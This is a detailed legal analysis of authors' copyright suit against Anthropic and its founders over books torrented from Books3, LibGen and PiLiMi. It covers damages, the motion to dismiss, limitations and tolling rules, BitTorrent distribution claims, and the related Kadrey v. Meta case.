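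The plaintiffs also say that their real losses are "essentially impossible to measure". They describe a growing market in licenses for AI training, including deals through the Copyright Clearance Center (which sells permissions on behalf of publishers and authors), and point out that buying a book does not include the right to train on it. Nobody knows what such a license for one novel would have cost in 2021, but a court can award statutory damages without that figure.

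A jury can also consider Anthropic's behavior when it sets statutory damages. The messages about PiLiMi and the remark about the "slog" could therefore increase an award substantially at trial, but they do not affect what any particular author receives under the settlement. James Bartolomei, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said in the EIN Presswire release that "a jury should decide what Anthropic owes them".

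The plaintiffs also argue in the complaint that Anthropic, which they value at $900 billion or more, would probably infringe again without a meaningful penalty. The $1.5 billion settlement is about a sixth of one percent of that valuation. But their own suit could add only about $131 million, less than a tenth of the settlement, at $150,000 for each of the 875 works.

The same arithmetic weakens Bartolomei's argument that investors in the share offering deserved to know about the exposure. A company selling shares should disclose serious legal risks, but $131 million is less than 0.02 percent of $900 billion. Even the maximum for all 1,802 works that owners validly withdrew from the settlement is about $270 million.

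His argument makes more sense if investors think about the books outside both the settlement and this suit. The settlement covers only a fraction of the more than seven million files Anthropic downloaded. Many of the rest are duplicates or books without a timely US registration, but a victory for the Shakespeare plaintiffs could encourage some of the copyright owners to sue.

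## Anthropic's case

Anthropic still denies that it infringed anyone's copyright, even though it is paying $1.5 billion to the owners of the books. In January 2026, nearly four months after Judge Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval, the company and the class's lawyers set out their positions in the *Bartz v Anthropic Case Management Statement* (2026). Anthropic "disputes infringement" there and maintains that any use it made of the authors' books was for training language models and was lawful, including as fair use. Companies often settle without admitting that they would have lost.

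Anthropic does not seem to have commented on the Shakespeare suit outside court. Its position appears mainly in its motion to dismiss, its filings in related suits and the prospectus for its share offering.

### Training, scanning and the settlement

Anthropic claims that every use of the books was for training, and it treats the downloading, the library and the training as one project. The plaintiffs want the court to judge the downloads separately. If Judge Pitts agrees with Anthropic, the company can use its victory on training to defend the downloads as well, although Alsup didn't accept this argument for pirated copies.

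Alsup's ruling is otherwise very good for Anthropic. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), he found that both the training and the permanent digital library Anthropic built from books it had bought were fair use. So he did not object to an AI company keeping a large collection of books indefinitely, as long as it had paid for them. That weakens the authors' argument that keeping the files was a wrong in itself, although they can reply that Anthropic never had a right to these particular files.

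Anthropic started buying printed books in bulk in 2024, often tens of thousands at a time, and scanning them into digital files for training. It has since bought and scanned millions. The publisher Cognella, which is suing Anthropic separately, describes the program in its complaint, and Anthropic (2026) quoted the description in a motion of 8 May. The company pointed out that Alsup had analyzed the scanning separately from the torrenting and found the scanning to be fair use.

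The scanning does not answer the main claim in the Shakespeare suit, because buying a book in 2024 does not undo an earlier download. But Anthropic can say that it has been paying for books since 2024 and has agreed to destroy the LibGen and PiLiMi files, which could help it resist the permanent injunction the authors want.

Anthropic can also argue that it has already offered a fair price for the downloads, which the owners of most listed books accepted. Faisal reported in late November that the first round of payments covers nearly 450,000 works. The Shakespeare plaintiffs with books on the list could have accepted the same offer. Instead, in Anthropic's view, they are asking for up to 50 times as much for the same conduct.

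Anthropic's statements about training are harder to reconcile. It says that any use of the books was for training, but Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) told class members that Anthropic also certified in the settlement that no commercial model used the LibGen or PiLiMi files. Both statements can be true, but the less Anthropic trained on the pirated books, the harder it is to explain why it needed to keep millions of them.

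### What Anthropic told investors

When Anthropic offered shares to the public, it had to describe the legal risks that could hurt its business. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. The discussion of risks takes up nearly 100 pages, according to the newsletter post *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), which reproduces the passage on copyright.

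In that passage, Anthropic tells investors that how some copyright doctrines apply to AI training "has not been authoritatively resolved by U.S. and non-U.S. courts". The newsletter describes the company's position as a good-faith belief in fair use on a novel question of law. In the newsletter's interpretation, Anthropic defends both how it acquired its training data and how it used it.

The warning is consistent with what Anthropic says in court, since no appeals court has reviewed Alsup's ruling on training. A company that told investors the question was closed would risk a shareholder lawsuit over a misleading prospectus.

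The phrase "good faith" could also affect the authors' damages, because an honest and reasonable belief in fair use is a defense against willfulness. But Anthropic wrote the prospectus in 2026, and a jury would want to know what Amodei and Mann believed in 2021 and 2022. The messages from those years would be much better evidence of that.

Other AI companies have also warned investors about copyright. PayAuthors' *Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic tell investors the AI copyright claims are* (2026) surveys the four companies' October filings and finds that they all describe the claims as real and ongoing. Google's parent company, Alphabet, says that Google is "and will continue to be" subject to such claims. The companies acknowledge that the lawsuits exist and could cost them money, but they do not admit that the authors are right.

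### The grounds for dismissal

Anthropic's motion to dismiss is much narrower than its general position. The table lists Anthropic's arguments, as PayAuthors summarizes them from the 9 October reply, and the part of the suit each could remove if Judge Pitts accepts it.

| Ground | Anthropic's argument | What it could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The authors sued too late. One sentence about when they discovered the infringement is not enough for 875 works, and Bartz did not pause the clock for every theory they now raise. | Possibly most or all of the suit |
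| Bartz settlement | Eight works are on the Works List but not on the court-approved list of opt-outs, so any relief must come from the Bartz court. | 8 works |
| Ownership | The registrations for 67 works name somebody else. The authors must explain how they came to own these works and identify any absent owners. | Up to 67 works |
| Uploading | The authors identify "no work, no recipient, and no completed transfer". | The distribution claims, but not the claims over copying |

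The second and third grounds affect at most 75 works between them, so even if Anthropic won on both, at least 800 would remain in the case. If it won on uploading, the authors could still sue over the downloads. Only the time-limit argument could end the suit, which is probably why Anthropic has kept returning to it.

Anthropic made a similar argument in its February motion to dismiss the first opt-out suit, brought by John Carreyrou and other authors. It pointed to a white paper of 9 December 2021 that disclosed its use of Books3, more than four years before the motion, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic moves to dismiss John Carreyrou's lawsuit filed by 5 authors* (2026). Anthropic also objected that Carreyrou had not alleged that his books were in Books3.

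Anthropic has also made the argument about the eight works before. In its May motion, it argued that the settlement barred Chicken Soup for the Soul from suing over seven of its books because they were on the Works List and nobody had opted them out. It found another 13 listed works among the 156 in Cognella's suit. Few works are involved, but Anthropic paid $1.5 billion partly to end claims over the listed books, and it doesn't want to pay for any of them twice.

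The Shakespeare plaintiffs may want to quote that motion. In it, Anthropic asked Judge Martínez-Olguín, who was then considering whether to approve the settlement, to take over the Chicken Soup and Cognella suits, arguing that those suits and Bartz all "challenge the same conduct". In October, by contrast, Anthropic argued that Bartz had not paused the time limit for the Shakespeare plaintiffs' claims about distribution and the central library, because the Bartz plaintiffs had never raised such claims.

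It is a little awkward for Anthropic to stress the opt-out suits' similarity to Bartz when seeking a particular judge, and to stress one suit's differences from Bartz when arguing that the claims are late. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a judge can hear two cases together when they involve the same events, even if the legal claims differ, and the May motion was about other plaintiffs. Anthropic did not get the judge it wanted, and both suits are now before Pitts.

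### What the motion leaves alone

The arguments that PayAuthors lists from the reply do not include fair use or a denial that the downloads took place. This does not mean that Anthropic has conceded either point. A defendant gains little by disputing the facts in a motion to dismiss, and defendants tend to raise fair use later because it usually depends on evidence about the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market.

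Anthropic has not yet contested the authors' account of the three downloads, the central library, and what Amodei and other senior staff knew and approved.

Anthropic would find it very difficult to deny the downloads later. It has agreed to destroy the files it torrented from LibGen and PiLiMi, and in the Carreyrou suit it relied on its own disclosure of Books3. It also argues that any uploading was automatic and triggered by other users, which presupposes that it used BitTorrent.

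Anthropic has much more room to dispute what its executives knew and why it kept the books. The plaintiffs quote selected messages and testimony, which Anthropic has not yet had to put in context. A message that looks damning in the complaint may look better or worse in the full conversation.

Anthropic is mostly asking for dismissal with leave to amend, which would let the authors revise their complaint and refile. The exception may be the eight works from the Works List, because no rewriting of the complaint would put them on the list of opt-outs. Anthropic could still gain from a dismissal with leave to amend. The authors might have to say when each of them learned of the downloads and how each came to own the disputed books, and the company could then challenge those answers one by one.

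Anthropic's request to pause discovery is similarly limited, as PayAuthors notes that it would not affect the downloads. Much of the evidence about the downloads already exists, because the parties in Bartz announced their settlement when fact discovery was about to close. Investigating the uploads would be new and expensive work, so it makes sense for Anthropic to resist that part first.

The pause could still hurt the authors. If the upload claims survive, the authors would have at most about six months, from the December hearing to the end of fact discovery, to find out what Anthropic's computers sent to other people. They would have less time if Pitts takes a while to decide.

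### Amodei and Mann

As far as is publicly known, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann have not responded separately to the allegations in the Shakespeare suit. PayAuthors describes the motion and the reply as Anthropic's, and none of the arguments in its summary is specific to the two men. The arguments about the time limit and ownership would help them as much as the company, since the authors are suing all three over the same books.

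In the music publishers' suit, Amodei asked the court on 3 August to dismiss the claim that he had directly infringed copyright through torrenting, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). Anthropic's own motion in that suit challenged only the claims about Claude's outputs and the removal of copyright information, not the torrenting claim against the company.

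The torrenting claim against Anthropic therefore probably survived when the judge dismissed claims against the company and Amodei in November. The difference between the two motions also suggests that Amodei might defend himself against the authors by arguing that he did not carry out the downloads, even if Anthropic has to answer for them. Mann would find that argument harder to make, because the Shakespeare plaintiffs allege that he torrented the LibGen books himself.

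## Whether the authors sued too late

Under section 507(b) of the US Copyright Act, copyright owners have three years to sue after a claim "accrued", but the act doesn't define that word. Anthropic downloaded the last of the pirated books in July 2022, and the Shakespeare plaintiffs sued almost four years later, on 17 June 2026. They argue that the three-year period began some time after the downloads and that it was paused for part of the time since. If both arguments fail, they sued too late.

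### When the clock starts

Under the injury rule, the period for suing begins on the day of the infringement, even if the owner doesn't know about it. Under the discovery rule, it begins when the owner learned of the infringement or would have learned of it with reasonable care. If a printer secretly printed copies of a novel in 2015 and the novelist could not have found out until 2020, she would have had until 2018 to sue under the injury rule and until 2023 under the discovery rule.

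The Ninth Circuit applied the discovery rule in *Roley v. New World Pictures* (1994) and again in *Starz Entertainment v. MGM* (2022). Judge Pitts has to follow these decisions, which gives the authors a large advantage for now.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the discovery rule applies to copyright claims. In *Warner Chappell v. Nealy* (May 2024), it only assumed that the rule applied. Sherman Nealy, a music producer, had sued in 2018 over uses of his songs that went back ten years. The Court ruled six to three that he could recover money for the older uses if his claims were timely. The three dissenters thought the Copyright Act almost certainly had no discovery rule. Later that month the Court declined to hear *Hearst Newspapers v. Martinelli*, which raised the question directly.

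Under *Nealy*, the authors could collect full damages for downloads in 2021 if they sued in time. But *Nealy* also points to a risk, because they would lose many of their claims if the Supreme Court adopted the injury rule while their suit was pending.

### How a class action stops the clock

In *American Pipe v. Utah* (1974), the Supreme Court held that filing a class action pauses the time limit on claims by everyone in the proposed class. Otherwise, each of them would have to file a separate suit in case the class action failed. In *Crown, Cork & Seal v. Parker* (1983), the Court extended the rule to class members who sue on their own. It reasoned that the right to opt out would mean little if the time to sue ran out during the class action.

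The pause ends for an author when they opt out of the class. Their remaining time to sue then starts running again, so an author who had eleven months left when the class action began has eleven months left after opting out. But a claim that had already expired when the class action began stays expired.

The Supreme Court held in *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018) that the pause does not extend the deadline for bringing a second class action. This rule does not affect the Shakespeare plaintiffs, who filed individual claims.

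### The dates under the injury rule

The table shows how the injury rule applies to the three downloads, using the dates in the *Complaint for Damages Based on Copyright Infringement*. This assumes that Bartz paused the clock from 19 August 2024 until the author opted out.

| Source | Download | Three years ended | When Bartz began | When the authors sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | January or February 2021 | January or February 2024 | Expired | Expired |
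| LibGen | June 2021 | June 2024 | Expired about two months earlier | Expired |
| PiLiMi | July 2022 | July 2025 | About eleven months left | Still alive |

An author who opted out on the last day, 9 February 2026, would have had until late December 2026 or January 2027 to sue over PiLiMi, depending on which day in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded the book. Even an author who opted out on 25 September 2025, the day Judge Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval, would have had until August 2026.

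Authors whose books were in both LibGen and PiLiMi might lose nothing under the injury rule, since they can collect statutory damages only once per book. But Anthropic did not download PiLiMi files it already had, so many books probably came from LibGen alone. The authors would have to find out which ones.

Under the injury rule, the Bartz class's LibGen claims would also have been late, by two months. Anthropic still agreed to pay for those books.

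The deadline may have been earlier for books that were never on the Works List. Christopher Ricci, who writes mysteries as Christopher Greyson, is suing over 17 such books, and the novelist Boo Walker over four. If these books fell outside the class that Alsup certified on 17 July 2025, Anthropic could argue that the pause ended for them on that day. The PiLiMi claims would then have expired between 29 May and 28 June 2026. The authors sued on 17 June, so those claims would be in time only if Anthropic downloaded the books on or after 20 July 2022.

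The authors can cite *DeFries v. Union Pacific* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit held that the pause continues when it is unclear whether a narrower class still includes somebody. The lawyers in Bartz were still working out which books qualified in July 2025, so writers whose books were left out could say they did not yet know they were outside the class.

### The dates under the discovery rule

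The discovery rule is much more favorable to the authors. They sued on 17 June 2026, so an author who had no reason to know of the infringement before 17 June 2023 sued in time, whichever collection the book came from. This holds even if Bartz did not pause the time limit.

The next table lists the main events that might have told an author what Anthropic had done.

| Event | Date | Three years later |
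|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a paper disclosing its use of Books3 | 9 December 2021 | 9 December 2024 |
| *The Atlantic* publishes a search tool for Books3 | 25 September 2023 | 25 September 2026 |
| Three authors file Bartz | 19 August 2024 | 19 August 2027 |
| *The Atlantic* publishes a search tool for LibGen | 20 March 2025 | 20 March 2028 |
| Alsup describes the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads in his fair use ruling | 23 June 2025 | 23 June 2028 |
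| The settlement administrator finishes notifying class members | 24 November 2025 | 24 November 2028 |

Of these events, only Anthropic's own paper is early enough to make the suit late, and it concerns only Books3. If the limitations period began with that paper, the Books3 claims would be too late even with the pause during Bartz. The period would have paused in August 2024 with 112 days left, resumed in July 2025 when Alsup refused to certify a Books3 class, and expired that November.

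But it seems unreasonable to expect a novelist to have learned about the copying from that paper. She would have had to come across a technical paper about language models, know that Books3 was a collection of pirated books, and search the dataset for her own titles. In a footnote to the complaint, the authors' lawyers cite two other early descriptions of the piracy, a newsletter post from November 2022 and a *Search Engine Journal* article from April 2023. Neither helps Anthropic much, because the post is about Bibliotik, the pirate site behind Books3, and the article is about whether ChatGPT, Bard and Dolly 2.0 had trained on pirated material.

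The search tool of September 2023 made it easy for authors to check whether their books were in Books3. However, *The Atlantic* presented Books3 mainly as a database that Meta had used, so an author who found her book there still had to connect the database with Anthropic. The Bartz plaintiffs evidently did so within a year. According to the docket entries in Justia's *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC*, they alleged that their works were in Books3 "based on public reporting", and in October 2024 Alsup ordered them to show Anthropic's lawyers the basis for that allegation.

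The authors have an even stronger argument that they sued in time over LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic did not disclose those downloads until Bartz was under way, and the 2025 LibGen search tool again covered a database that Meta had used. An author who searched it would have learned that LibGen had her book, but not that Anthropic had copied it.

The time limit is tighter for claims the authors add later. The discovery date for claims in the August 2026 amendment can be no earlier than August 2023, which is before the Books3 search tool appeared. If the authors add new books on the last permitted day, 15 January 2027, the cutoff moves to January 2024, after the tool appeared. They might then have to rely on the pause from Bartz, or on a federal rule that sometimes treats an amendment as part of the original complaint.

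### One sentence for 875 books

Anthropic mainly objects that one sentence about discovering the infringement is not enough for so many works. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic also says the authors do not dispute that their claims are late if the limitations period runs from the injury. Under that rule, the PiLiMi claims would be late only if Bartz did not pause the period.

The original complaint has only one sentence on the subject, in paragraph 230. The plaintiffs say they could not reasonably have discovered that their books were in Anthropic's "private, internal database" until 24 November 2025, when class members had received direct notice. They add that the Bartz settlement paused their claims, or that the relevant date was 9 February 2026, the deadline for opting out.

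The sentence matters at this stage because a judge can normally dismiss a claim as late on a motion like this only if the complaint itself clearly shows that the claim is late. The authors give download dates that are all more than three years before they sued, so the complaint would show that the claims are late without the discovery rule or a pause.

Anthropic is right that the sentence is weak. It gives every plaintiff the same dates, although their circumstances differ. Jordi Castells told the Bartz court that he never received a notice. Ricci and Walker have books that were not on the Works List, and they could not have learned about those books from a notice. Nobody discovered anything on 9 February 2026, which was just a deadline.

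The sentence also claims more than it needs to. The authors only have to show that they had no reason to know before June 2023, rather than that they were ignorant until November 2025. Most of them should be able to plead that fairly easily if they have to revise the complaint. Anthropic could then check their answers against old emails, newsletters and social media posts. A plaintiff who was complaining about Claude and Books3 in early 2023 would have a serious problem.

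In April 2025, at the same stage of litigation against OpenAI, the federal court for the Southern District of New York held that the time limit did not bar copyright claims over copying that took place more than three years before the plaintiffs sued. The decision does not bind Judge Pitts.

In February, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, Anthropic objected that the Carreyrou plaintiffs did not say in their complaint when they learned of the infringement and gave no facts to support delaying or pausing the limitations period. The Shakespeare lawyers filed four months later and seem to have written paragraph 230 of their complaint to avoid the same objection.

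Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic argued the three-year limit bars the "amended" claims of authors who opted out. This is probably the Carreyrou suit, since news of the amended Shakespeare complaint did not appear until August. MLex's *Anthropic moves to dismiss writers' amended US copyright claims* (2026) describes what seems to be the same motion, dated 30 July. In it, Anthropic argues that the authors have not shown that Claude reproduces their books, which the Shakespeare plaintiffs had not claimed. The timing also fits the Carreyrou suit, because a judge had recently ordered that group to sue each AI company separately, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*.

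### Which claims Bartz paused

Anthropic also argues that Bartz did not pause the time limit for suing on the distribution and central-library claims, because the Bartz complaint did not include them. The authors probably don't need the pause if the discovery rule applies. They do need it if a court applies the injury rule, or decides that some of them should have known about the copying before June 2023.

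The Ninth Circuit held in *Tosti v. City of Los Angeles* (1985) that an individual suit does not have to be identical to the class action to benefit from the pause. But in *Crown, Cork & Seal*, Justice Lewis Powell wrote separately that the later claims should involve the same evidence and witnesses as the class action. Time limits are meant to let defendants preserve evidence while it is fresh, and defendants have no warning from a class action about one thing that they should preserve evidence about another.

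By that test, Anthropic has a good argument on distribution. It made much the same point in August 2025, before the Shakespeare suit was filed, in a brief opposing music publishers who were suing it. *Defendant's Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Second Amended Complaint* (2025) states that Bartz "involves only downloading allegations" and that defending a claim about uploads would require new experts and a new factual investigation. If Pitts agrees and the injury rule applies, the distribution claims over LibGen expired in June 2024 and those over PiLiMi in July 2025.

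Its argument about the central library is much weaker. The library was at the center of the Bartz case by the summer of 2025, regardless of what the 2024 complaint said, and the Shakespeare suit would involve largely the same witnesses and documents.

The library claim could be valuable under the injury rule because each new act of copying has its own three-year limit, as the Supreme Court explained in *Petrella v. MGM* (2014). The authors allege that Anthropic copied their books again when it saved them to the central library, but they do not say when. If Bartz paused this claim, an author who opted out on the last day could sue over any library copy made after late December 2021. Without the pause, the copy would have to date from June 2023 or later. Keeping a file probably does not count as a new act of copying, because the law gives owners a right over copying, not possession.

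### The music publishers' failed amendment

A court has already rejected one late attempt to sue Anthropic over torrenting. Concord and other music publishers sued the company in October 2023 for using song lyrics to train Claude. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025) reports that they asked to add claims about BitTorrent to that suit in August 2025. They argued that they had learned of the torrenting only from Alsup's class certification order the month before. They said LibGen held more than a thousand illegal copies of their sheet music.

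Anthropic replied that the publishers had known for a year. The Bartz complaint of August 2024 mentioned Books3, LibGen and Z-Library, and a footnote quoted an *Atlantic* article saying that such collections circulate through BitTorrent. The publishers cited those paragraphs of the complaint that same month, when they opposed Anthropic's attempt to have the two cases treated as related. They then let the 2 December 2024 deadline for amendments pass.

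Judge Eumi Lee refused the amendment on 8 October 2025. She gave her reasons aloud at the hearing and did not repeat them in the written order, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026).

The ruling was about the deadline for amendments, not the three-year limit on suing, though Anthropic might still cite it as a sign that copyright owners should have found out sooner. A party that misses a court's deadline for amendments must show "good cause", which mostly means showing that it worked diligently to meet the schedule. A delay of several months can be too long under that test, even if the party has years left to sue. The judge can also refuse an amendment because it would disrupt a case nearly ready for trial. Anthropic argued this as well, pointing out that only eight weeks remained for fact discovery.

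The refusal also did not end the publishers' claims. Bloomberg Law's *Music Firms Threaten Anthropic With New Suit Including Piracy Claim* (2025) reported that the publishers had warned in September that they would sue separately if they lost. They did so on 28 January 2026.

The Shakespeare plaintiffs were in a different position from the publishers, who already had lawyers in a case against Anthropic and had read the Bartz complaint closely enough to cite it. Even if the authors should have known everything on the day that complaint became public, the discovery rule would have given them until 19 August 2027 to sue.

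## Whether Anthropic gave copies to others, and whether its founders are liable

The authors have much less evidence that Anthropic distributed their books to other people than that it downloaded them. Proving distribution would not raise the maximum award, since an author gets one statutory award per book whether Anthropic copied it, distributed it or did both. But the distribution claim could become very important if the court decides that the downloading was fair use, because Anthropic would then need a separate justification for distributing the books, and training a model doesn't obviously provide one.

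### How BitTorrent works

BitTorrent users download files from one another, rather than all from the same server as on an ordinary website. To share a collection of books, someone first makes a torrent, a small file that contains none of the books. It lists the names and sizes of the book files, specifies how they are divided into pieces of equal size, and includes a hash for each piece so that a downloader can check that it arrived intact.

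The downloader opens the torrent in a program called a client. The client gets the internet addresses of peers, other people who have or want the same files, usually from a server called a tracker. The client requests missing pieces from many peers at once and checks each piece against its hash.

An ordinary client also starts uploading almost immediately, offering each piece to peers who lack it as soon as that piece is complete, even if the rest of the download will take days. Standard clients favor peers who upload to them, so uploading tends to speed up a download. After the download finishes, the client normally keeps uploading, which is called seeding, until someone stops it or it reaches a preset limit.

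Users can limit uploading at both stages. Most clients let them cap the upload speed, and many can stop seeding automatically. Blocking all uploads during a download is harder with some clients, but possible. In 2006 researchers at ETH Zurich built a client that could download whole files without uploading anything.

Anthropic's lawyers told a court in 2026 that BitTorrent clients "differ in their default upload settings" and in how far a user can suppress uploading, as Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. Whether Anthropic uploaded anything therefore depends on which client it used and how the client was configured, neither of which is public.

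The downloads took place in 2021 and 2022, but they may have left several kinds of records:

| Record | What it could show | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Client settings and the server's command history | Which client Anthropic used and whether anyone tried to limit uploads | Anthropic may not have kept them |
| The client's running totals | How much data it uploaded from each torrent | They don't show which books the data came from |
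| Cloud or network traffic records | How much data left the machine, and sometimes where it went | Companies often delete them within months |
| Records held by trackers and peers | Upload totals that the client reported, or pieces that a peer received | Strangers hold them, if they still exist |

Even good records might not show whether Anthropic uploaded a particular author's books. LibGen's torrents hold about 1,000 books each, so a torrent client's totals could show that two gigabytes were uploaded from one torrent without showing whose books were included.

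Proof that Anthropic uploaded some data would not by itself prove that it uploaded all 875 works. If its client uploaded a tenth as much data as it downloaded, and peers requested pieces at random, the chance that any given piece was uploaded at least once would be slightly under 10 percent. For that chance to exceed 50 percent, Anthropic would have had to upload about 70 percent as much as it downloaded. Real requests are not random, however, and a book spread over several pieces has a better chance of being partly uploaded than any single piece has of being uploaded.

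### What counts as distribution

The Copyright Act gives owners the exclusive right to distribute copies of a work to the public by selling, renting or lending them or otherwise transferring ownership. Congress wrote this in 1976 with physical copies in mind, but courts now apply it to files. In *Columbia Pictures v. Fung* (2013), a case about websites that offered torrents, the Ninth Circuit explained that uploading copyrighted material violates the distribution right and downloading it violates the right to copy.

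Anthropic can still argue that distributing a book requires someone else to receive it. The Ninth Circuit said in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007) that distribution requires "actual dissemination" of a copy. In *Atlantic Recording v. Howell* (2008), a file-sharing case, a federal court in Arizona similarly held that offering songs for download was not enough.

The authors can respond with *Hotaling v. Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints* (1997), which the same *Perfect 10* opinion discusses. In *Hotaling*, another appeals court held that a library distributed an unauthorized work by holding it and listing it in its catalog, even though nobody could show that a visitor had borrowed it. That court worried that a library could otherwise benefit from failing to keep records.

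The Ninth Circuit said that rule didn't apply to Google, which had no collection of the pictures in dispute, but it did not reject the rule. Anthropic did have a collection, and an ordinary client sends its peers a list of the pieces it can supply. It is therefore reasonable to argue that the rule applies to Anthropic, but "actual dissemination" states the law more clearly, and Judge Pitts will probably start from it.

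According to PayAuthors, Anthropic also argues that it sent at most pieces of files. Taking only part of a work can still infringe copyright. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had quoted about 300 words from former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir. Those words were readable, but a fragment of a compressed ebook may be useless on its own, so Anthropic can argue that sending one is not distributing a copy of the book.

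However, one piece of a torrent can be larger than a whole book. The torrent's creator chooses the piece size, which is often several megabytes in a large collection, and a novel without pictures can take up less than one megabyte. The authors could use the LibGen torrents to work out how many pieces each of their books occupies, without Anthropic's help. They would still need evidence of what Anthropic sent to others, because clients transfer pieces in smaller blocks and can collect them from different peers.

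Anthropic's remaining argument is that any upload was automatic and that other users triggered it. The argument relies on the idea that a direct infringer must have caused the infringement. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a company directly liable for running servers that automatically passed on pictures its users had posted.

The comparison with Giganews seems poor. Giganews had not chosen the pictures, while Anthropic allegedly chose to load LibGen and PiLiMi into a BitTorrent client. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit said that selecting material for transmission can make a company directly liable. *Fung* also treats BitTorrent users' uploads as infringement, even though their software sends the files automatically.

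Direct infringement does not require intent, so showing that nobody at Anthropic wanted to share books would not help the company much, though it could reduce the damages. If the client had a setting that prevented uploads and Anthropic left it off, describing the uploads as automatic would be less convincing.

### The missing evidence of an upload

In its October reply, Anthropic said the authors had identified "no work, no recipient, and no completed transfer". That is a fair criticism of the original complaint, but it is hard to decide how many of these details the authors should have to know before they can demand evidence.

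A complaint has to make a claim plausible, not prove it. In *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), the Ninth Circuit allowed a plaintiff to allege facts "on information and belief" when the defendant, rather than the plaintiff, had access to them. The court took the rule from *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), a New York case about file sharing. The rule fits the authors' situation quite well, because they cannot see Anthropic's settings or traffic records and had no reason to monitor its BitTorrent connections in 2021.

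But plaintiffs cannot sue just to find out whether they have a claim. The Supreme Court said in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that a complaint containing only conclusions does not entitle a plaintiff to discovery. Anthropic might also cite *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), where the Ninth Circuit rejected a BitTorrent claim against a man whose internet address had appeared in a group sharing a film. He ran an adult care home, where several people could have used the connection.

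In that case, the film company had evidence of file sharing from a particular address but did not know who was responsible. Here, the authors say they know who ran the client, but they have no record of a transfer.

The authors' allegation that Anthropic uploaded something should probably survive a challenge, because they say it downloaded millions of books through BitTorrent, where uploading is normally switched on. Requiring them to name a recipient before discovery seems too demanding, since the recipients are strangers on the internet. Anthropic's argument that the authors should connect each of their books to LibGen or PiLiMi is stronger, because the company didn't use BitTorrent for Books3.

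The arguments that PayAuthors summarizes also do not include a simple denial that Anthropic uploaded anything, though its silence at this stage is not an admission. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by showing that its software uploaded nothing.

According to PayAuthors's summary, Anthropic's motion of 19 October 2026 would postpone the search for evidence until Pitts decides whether the upload claims can continue. On such requests, judges in Northern California often consider whether the pending motion to dismiss could settle the issue, and whether they can decide that motion without the disputed evidence. Both points favor Anthropic. Its position is somewhat circular, since it faults the authors for lacking facts while asking the court to delay their access to the evidence, but the rules on dismissal exist partly to spare defendants expensive searches over weak claims.

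The authors can point out that in April another judge in the same court, Eumi Lee, denied Anthropic's request for an indefinite halt to the music publishers' second suit. She wrote in the *Concord Music v. Anthropic Stay Order* (2026) that a long stay was more likely to delay than to speed up a resolution of the related cases, and that discovery on the BitTorrent claims "should proceed". Anthropic's October request is easier to grant because it covers only part of the evidence and the delay would end when Pitts rules.

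The April order also weakens Anthropic's complaint about the cost, because if it has to investigate its torrenting for the music publishers, it can reuse some of that work for the authors. In September 2025, a magistrate judge in the publishers' first suit ordered Anthropic to hand over the text and metadata of the LibGen and PiLiMi datasets and the unredacted Bartz briefs, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). That material could help identify the books Anthropic had, although it wouldn't show which ones went to other people.

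If Pitts waits until the December hearing to grant the pause, it will cover only the time he needs to rule on dismissal.

### The same dispute in *Kadrey v. Meta*

Authors suing Meta have progressed further with their claim that the company uploaded books. *Kadrey v. Meta* is a proposed class action over the books Meta used for its Llama models. In January 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria let the authors add claims about torrenting and ordered Meta to testify about seeding, according to PayAuthors' *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims* (2026). Meta won on training five months later, but the claim that it had distributed books remained.

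The Kadrey authors have evidence the Shakespeare plaintiffs lack. Their lawyers say Meta's records show that it distributed pirated material to BitTorrent peers in 2024. They also found that a Meta engineer had written a script to prevent seeding, but according to Van der Sar, it apparently did not stop uploads while the downloads were still running.

Meta can present the script as an effort to avoid sharing books, but the authors can use it to show that people at Meta knew about the uploading and could control at least some of it.

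Meta argues that uploading is "an inherent characteristic of the BitTorrent protocol" and was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use. Anthropic currently says instead that the authors have not identified any uploads it made. If evidence of uploads emerges, Anthropic could adopt Meta's argument, but it would then have to explain why it could not have used a BitTorrent client that didn't upload.

In December 2025 the Kadrey authors asked to add a contributory infringement claim, alleging that Meta had helped both its BitTorrent peers and the operators of the shadow libraries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Authors Ask to Update Meta AI Copyright Suit With Torrent Claim* (2025). Chhabria "reluctantly" agreed in March 2026, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026).

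He was angry with the authors' lawyers. They said new evidence from Meta had made the claim possible. He called this "a bunch of doubletalk", because they had relied on the same alleged uploads for their distribution claim in November 2024. He let them add the claim mainly because he feared a mistake by the lawyers could harm thousands of absent class members. Meta had to fight the same claim anyway in a related suit by Entrepreneur Media.

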